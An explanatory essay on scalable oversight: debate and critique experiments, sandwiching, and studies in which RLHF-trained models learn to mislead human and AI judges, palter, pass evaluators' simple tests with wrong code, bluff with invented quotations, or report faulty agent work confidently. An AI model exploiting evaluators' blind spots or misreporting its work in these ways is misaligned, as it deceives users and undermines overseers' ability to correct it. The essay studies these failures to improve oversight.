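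The critique helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. In the successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as before. The critics seldom invented flaws, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object, especially on the logic puzzles. If that holds for other work, an objection from a critic who was free to agree deserves more attention than approval from the same critic.

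How the reader words the request therefore matters. If the founder tells an AI to argue that his program is unsafe, it will do so whether or not the program is safe, so he learns nothing from the mere fact that it objected. He could learn more by asking, "Is this program safe to launch? If not, show me one thing that goes wrong." An objection would then be some evidence of a problem, and the AI might also demonstrate it.

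He still has to avoid the weaker judges' habit of accepting the critic's claims as correct. He can't read code, so he can test a claim only when the critic gives him something to try, such as logging out and pressing the back button to see whether the last person's booking reappears.

An objection that a non-expert can't evaluate can still help him decide what to pay an expert to check. Suppose one AI says a program is safe and an independent critic objects to the way the program stores card details. Without deciding which is right, he can send both explanations to an engineer and ask her to begin with that part of the code.

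### Testing second opinions on work that is beyond the reader

Carro and colleagues asked human judges to assess short factual claims that a good encyclopedia could settle. Elasky and colleagues used difficult work, but the judges were AI models. Neither experiment shows what happens when a person who can't code reads one AI's criticism of a program written by another AI.

Researchers could recruit people like the founder and give them programs that current models have written, each with the model's own account of whether the program is safe. Security engineers would examine every program thoroughly beforehand so the researchers knew which accounts were wrong. The participants would first judge some programs unaided. If they did better than chance, they could check some of the work themselves, and the researchers would need harder programs.

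Each participant would then see the first AI's account alone, the account with a second AI's verdict, the account with one independent critique, or a full exchange between the two AIs. The critic should be free to agree with the first AI. Researchers should also record whether participants tried anything the critic suggested, because this distinguished the successful judges from the others in Elasky and colleagues' study.

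The groups would have to be much larger than in past experiments. If the true accuracies were 48.8% with one-sided advice and 57.6% with debate, the rates Carro and colleagues observed, researchers would need about 500 people in each group, making one judgment each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should compare every group with a reader who always believes the first AI, and with one who believes it unless the second disagrees. If people who weighed the arguments did no better than that second reader, non-experts could skip the debate and use a second AI only to warn them when it disagrees with the first.

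## When the reader's verdict trains or approves the AI

If the founder believes a wrong answer, he bears the loss himself, but if he also clicks the thumbs-up button and the company trains on such ratings, the next version of the AI becomes slightly more likely to give other people similar answers. By rating the answer he helps oversee the AI, as do the people companies pay to rate answers for training and the engineers who approve changes that AI agents propose to working systems.

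An ordinary reader's mistakes don't change the AI, but training on an overseer's verdicts makes whatever she approves more common, including any kind of error she tends to accept. Scalable oversight refers to methods, such as debate, by which people or weaker models supervise AI whose work they could not assess unaided.

The best-known way of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, an AI judge replaces the people. A model is reward hacking when it raises its score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring, without doing better work.

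### Scoring non-experts against experts

A method of oversight is hard to test if the overseer can't check the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) built a research programme around a test called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had suggested the year before. Researchers choose a task that experts can do but non-experts can't. Without help from the experts, the non-experts work with an AI model until they think they have the right answers. The researchers then compare these answers with the experts'. If the method falls short, they change it and test it again.

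The first method was just to let people talk to the model, which worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" on two sets of hard questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the test to people like the founder, who describe the software they want in ordinary language and can't review the resulting code. It measures a method by how much of the gap between non-expert and expert supervision the method closes. If non-experts alone get 50% right, experts get 90%, and non-experts using the method get 80%, the method has closed three quarters of the gap.

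Sandwiching can test a method only on questions that experts can answer, so a method that passes might still fail on questions nobody can answer yet. A single test also can't show what happens after a model has trained on non-experts' verdicts for thousands of steps.

### How approval becomes evidence of error

Suppose 80% of an AI's answers are right, and an overseer accepts 74% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones, as readers of one-sided explanations did in Palod and colleagues' study. Out of 1,000 answers, she accepts 592 right ones and 116 wrong ones, so 84% of the answers she accepts are right.

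Now suppose training leaves the AI's accuracy at 80% but makes its wrong answers so convincing that she accepts 90% of them. She then accepts 592 right answers and 180 wrong ones. Only 77% of the answers she accepts are right, less than the 80% she would get by picking at random, so her approval is now evidence against an answer. Of the 228 answers she rejects, 208 (91%) are right. Yet her approval rate has risen from 71% to 77%, so a company that looked only at approvals would think the AI had improved.

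This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose half of the wrong answers contain mistakes she usually spots, and she accepts 26% of them. The other half contain mistakes she usually misses, and she accepts 90% of those. She still accepts 58% of wrong answers overall. If each round of training reproduces each kind of answer in proportion to how often she approved it, the results are as follows.

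| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers she approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 71% |
| 1 | 84% | 74% |
| 2 | 83% | 76% |
| 5 | 75% | 78% |
| 10 | 53% | 82% |

The first round helps because it mostly removes mistakes she can see. After that, the mistakes she can't see spread faster than the right answers, because she approves them more often. Real training can also make right answers more convincing, which would slow the decline. But her approval rate rises in every round, so she can't tell from it that training should have stopped after the first.

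### Evaluators who got worse

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) was the first direct demonstration of this with human evaluators and an ordinary training method. People judged answers the model gave before and after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, and could see the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

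The models' answers hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The table shows the evaluators' overall error rate and how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and source of the training signal | Evaluators wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgments of similar answers | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
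| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program after training than before and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

The programming result shows that a model can learn to pass the kind of tests an evaluator writes without writing correct programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. After this training, its wrong programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, even though the model had never seen them. In one example, the program written after training passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with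 58.3% for the one written before, but only the program written after training got past the evaluator. The programs written after training were also harder to read, so people depended more on their tests.

When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the faulty reward signal, not reinforcement learning as such.

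The models were small even for 2024, the programming result barely reached statistical significance, and a serious developer would use a less crude signal for code than two easy tests. But the evaluators were experienced readers and programmers, and the founder would probably be easier to mislead. Wen and colleagues also point out that spot checks may miss the problem, because the developers doing them are human and could be misled too.

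### Models that stop reporting what they have found

A model that misleads its overseers may still have the right information. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop in which an assistant could see the products' features but the customer could see only their prices. Sometimes the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, sometimes it didn't, and sometimes the assistant had no information about whether it did.

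| What the assistant could see | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training for user satisfaction made the assistant's "yes" very weak evidence that a product has a feature. A customer who starts out 50% confident that the product has the feature should become 88% confident after a "yes" from the original assistant, but only 59% confident after a "yes" from the trained one. Yet after training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating.

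The assistant still tracked the facts. When Liang and colleagues put the same points to it as multiple-choice questions, the probabilities it gave changed much less than its claims did. In this experiment, much of the assistant's indifference to truth came from rewarding it for pleasing people, whereas Magnus had argued that chatbots are indifferent to truth because they model only discourse.

Training also increased paltering, misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The estimated harm to the customer from each instance nearly doubled, and paltering became the most damaging of the four kinds of misleading language in the study. A trial summary that leaves out the age limit misleads in the same way, and a patient who rates it before she learns about the limit may well give it the top rating.

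The table's figures come from one small model, Llama-3-8b, and a second AI classified its claims. Nobody has published figures like these for the models people use now.

### Fooling several judges at once

Many developers now use AI judges, and experiments show that models learn to exploit these too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model to satisfy three AI judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by a fourth judge, which was not used in the training, also rose, from 56% to 85%. Because the judges share weaknesses, approval from a judge outside the training does not guarantee that an answer is correct.

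Some of the mistakes are simple. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a strong judge accepted a tidy solution to a school arithmetic problem. Every step of the solution was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested one remedy that made the judge commit to its own answer before ruling on the model's. The judge then accepted only about 1% of wrong answers, even though it could see the model's solution while working out its own. This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem, which rules out the schoolteacher and most non-experts.

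*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a remedy that doesn't need a better judge. During training, the model is given a label describing how strict its evaluator is. After training, the label describes a very strict evaluator. The rate at which the model wrongly agreed with users fell from 48% to 22% on average. But the problem persisted in three of the nine training runs, so a developer would have to check each run against known answers.

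### Debate as a training method

In debate, an opponent who gains by exposing mistakes helps the overseer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, compared debate with ordinary RLAIF. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Flash Lite, which they left unchanged. They had an answer key, but in the comparison they used it only for measurement.

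In the standard version, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, a critic wrote a short attack on the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against. The same model learned both roles.

Under standard training, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, much as in the ten-round example above. The solver began using authoritative language and shortcuts, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept most of its gains.

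Peak accuracy was 72.6% with standard training, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the researchers used an answer key to reward correct answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between standard training and training with the key, but that is only about two percentage points. Keeping the gains matters more than their size at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and would probably train past it.

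The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without word limits, it wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time. Even with limits, it kept other bad habits. In one version, it was told to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did, because it got no reward for agreeing. An objection from a critic trained like this is much weaker evidence of a mistake than one from Elasky and colleagues' critic, which was free to agree.

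When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. According to the same paper, Wells and colleagues (2026) also found that debate training raised accuracy but that their critic learned to win with spurious objections.

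A separate test suggests why the judge doesn't always accept the right verdict. A critic trained on the right verdicts became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it was much slower to learn how to persuade the judge of the right verdict.

In another variant, the judge compared two solutions instead of judging one at a time, which led to reward hacking sooner. This is worrying because popular sources of human feedback ask people to choose the better of two answers.

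So debate training delayed the problem under a weaker judge, in a subject with definite answers. It is still unknown whether it would delay it for advice about drugs or research plans, or with human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges, but nobody had trained the debaters to win those judges' votes. A model trained on thousands of such verdicts might be harder to judge.

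### Reports from AI agents inside laboratories

People at AI companies now face this problem in their daily work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in the agents.

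Agents do too much work for close checking to be practical. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that most researchers had at least four running at once at the busiest time of day. A researcher who did nothing but review would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Staff must therefore learn much of what was done from the agents' own reports.

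Those reports are not always reliable. The Decoder describes case studies on rewriting scientific software in which agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but often presented faulty code with full confidence. Suppose an agent reported success on every two-to-four-hour task, and a reviewer accepted 74% of the true reports and 58% of the false ones. Only about 52% of the reports she accepted would be true. The real figure is probably much higher, because OpenAI's researchers are experts, many failures are obvious, and agents sometimes admit them. But the example shows why a reviewer needs to know the success rate for each kind of task. OpenAI puts it at 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

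Long tasks are harder for AI judges as well. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of agents that operate computers, and in one set of tasks 88% of the judges' errors were approvals of failed work. Accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once a task ran past 16 steps, because the judges saw only the last five screenshots and couldn't confirm that the earlier steps had gone well. An engineer who reads only an agent's closing summary is in much the same position.

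One mistake can also spread through later work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts on 7 October after a sign error undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others that day. Outsiders who examine AI systems sometimes have to rely on AI too. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an independent investigation that needed an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's own models.

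### What the three views ask of an overseer

Preemption, or relying on an AI's record instead of one's own judgment, can lead an ordinary reader to accept every answer. That can be good advice about what to believe, because a poor judge who overrules a reliable AI rejects more right answers than wrong ones. But it can be useless for deciding what to reward, because an overseer who approves everything gives right and wrong answers the same reward, and the model can't learn the difference from her verdicts.

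A reader can keep her belief about an answer separate from her verdict on it. She may believe the answer because the AI is usually right, but record "can't tell" because she found no evidence for or against it. If she lets the AI's reputation raise her rating, training will reward the AI for its reputation.

An AI's track record also goes out of date sooner when the reader's verdicts train it. Each round of training changes the model, and if it learns her blind spots, its past successes are weaker evidence that its next answer is right.

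People who want someone to be accountable for each claim would have a named person approve the work. The Rundown AI describes a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Her approval is some evidence that the repair is sound if she has time to examine it and would bear the consequences if it failed. If several agents are waiting for her, she may approve it only because the report looked fine. The threat of blame can make this worse, since a nervous approver may reward whichever report reassures her most.

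This can conflict with choosing judges by their record. An automated judge may make fewer mistakes than any available engineer, but it can't lose its job. A sensible compromise is to let the automated judge give most individual verdicts and make a person answerable for choosing it, testing it and deciding when to stop using it.

Those who trust only what they can test would have the overseer reward only what she has checked. This is the safest rule for a single answer, but in training it encourages the model to optimize for the checks, as happened with Wen and colleagues' programs. It also doesn't reward the model for doing well at anything she can't check, such as choosing a worthwhile experiment. She should therefore vary her checks and keep some of them out of training, even though publishing them all would make it easier for outsiders to hold her to account.

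Occasional expert audits help with all of this. Suppose an approved answer earns the model 1 point, an admission that it doesn't know earns nothing, and experts audit a random fraction *a* of approved answers, replacing the point with a penalty of *k* if the answer is wrong. A wrong answer that always wins approval then earns (1 − *a*) − *ak* on average. Admitting ignorance pays better when

*k* > (1 − *a*)/*a*.

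If experts audit one answer in 20, the penalty must be more than 19 points. If they catch only half of the errors in the answers they audit, the penalty must be more than 39 points. Rare, large penalties make training less stable, so a developer might prefer to pay for more audits. Under any of these schemes, the model's honesty is limited by how hard it is to fool the experts.

### Testing a judge before relying on it

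Before anyone trains a model on the verdicts of a judge, human or model, researchers should test the judge on answers they know to be right or wrong and record separately how often it accepts each kind. Wrongly accepted answers deserve the most attention because, as Elasky and colleagues observe, they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongly rejected ones only withhold a reward.

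The wrong answers should come from a model that has trained against this judge or a similar one, because planted errors can make a check look more reliable than it is. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had been almost perfect at finding flaws deliberately trained into a model. It did little better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary RLHF.

If a critic will help the judge, Elasky and colleagues suggest also checking beforehand that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. The effort is small compared with the harm from training on bad verdicts.

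The researchers then need to repeat the measurements during training, on fresh questions that never feed into the reward. They would need about 250 wrong answers per measurement to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 58% to 70% in how often a judge accepts wrong answers. If one answer in five is wrong, each measurement requires about 1,250 answers already known to be right or wrong. The researchers should stop training on that judge if approvals keep rising but accuracy on those answers doesn't.
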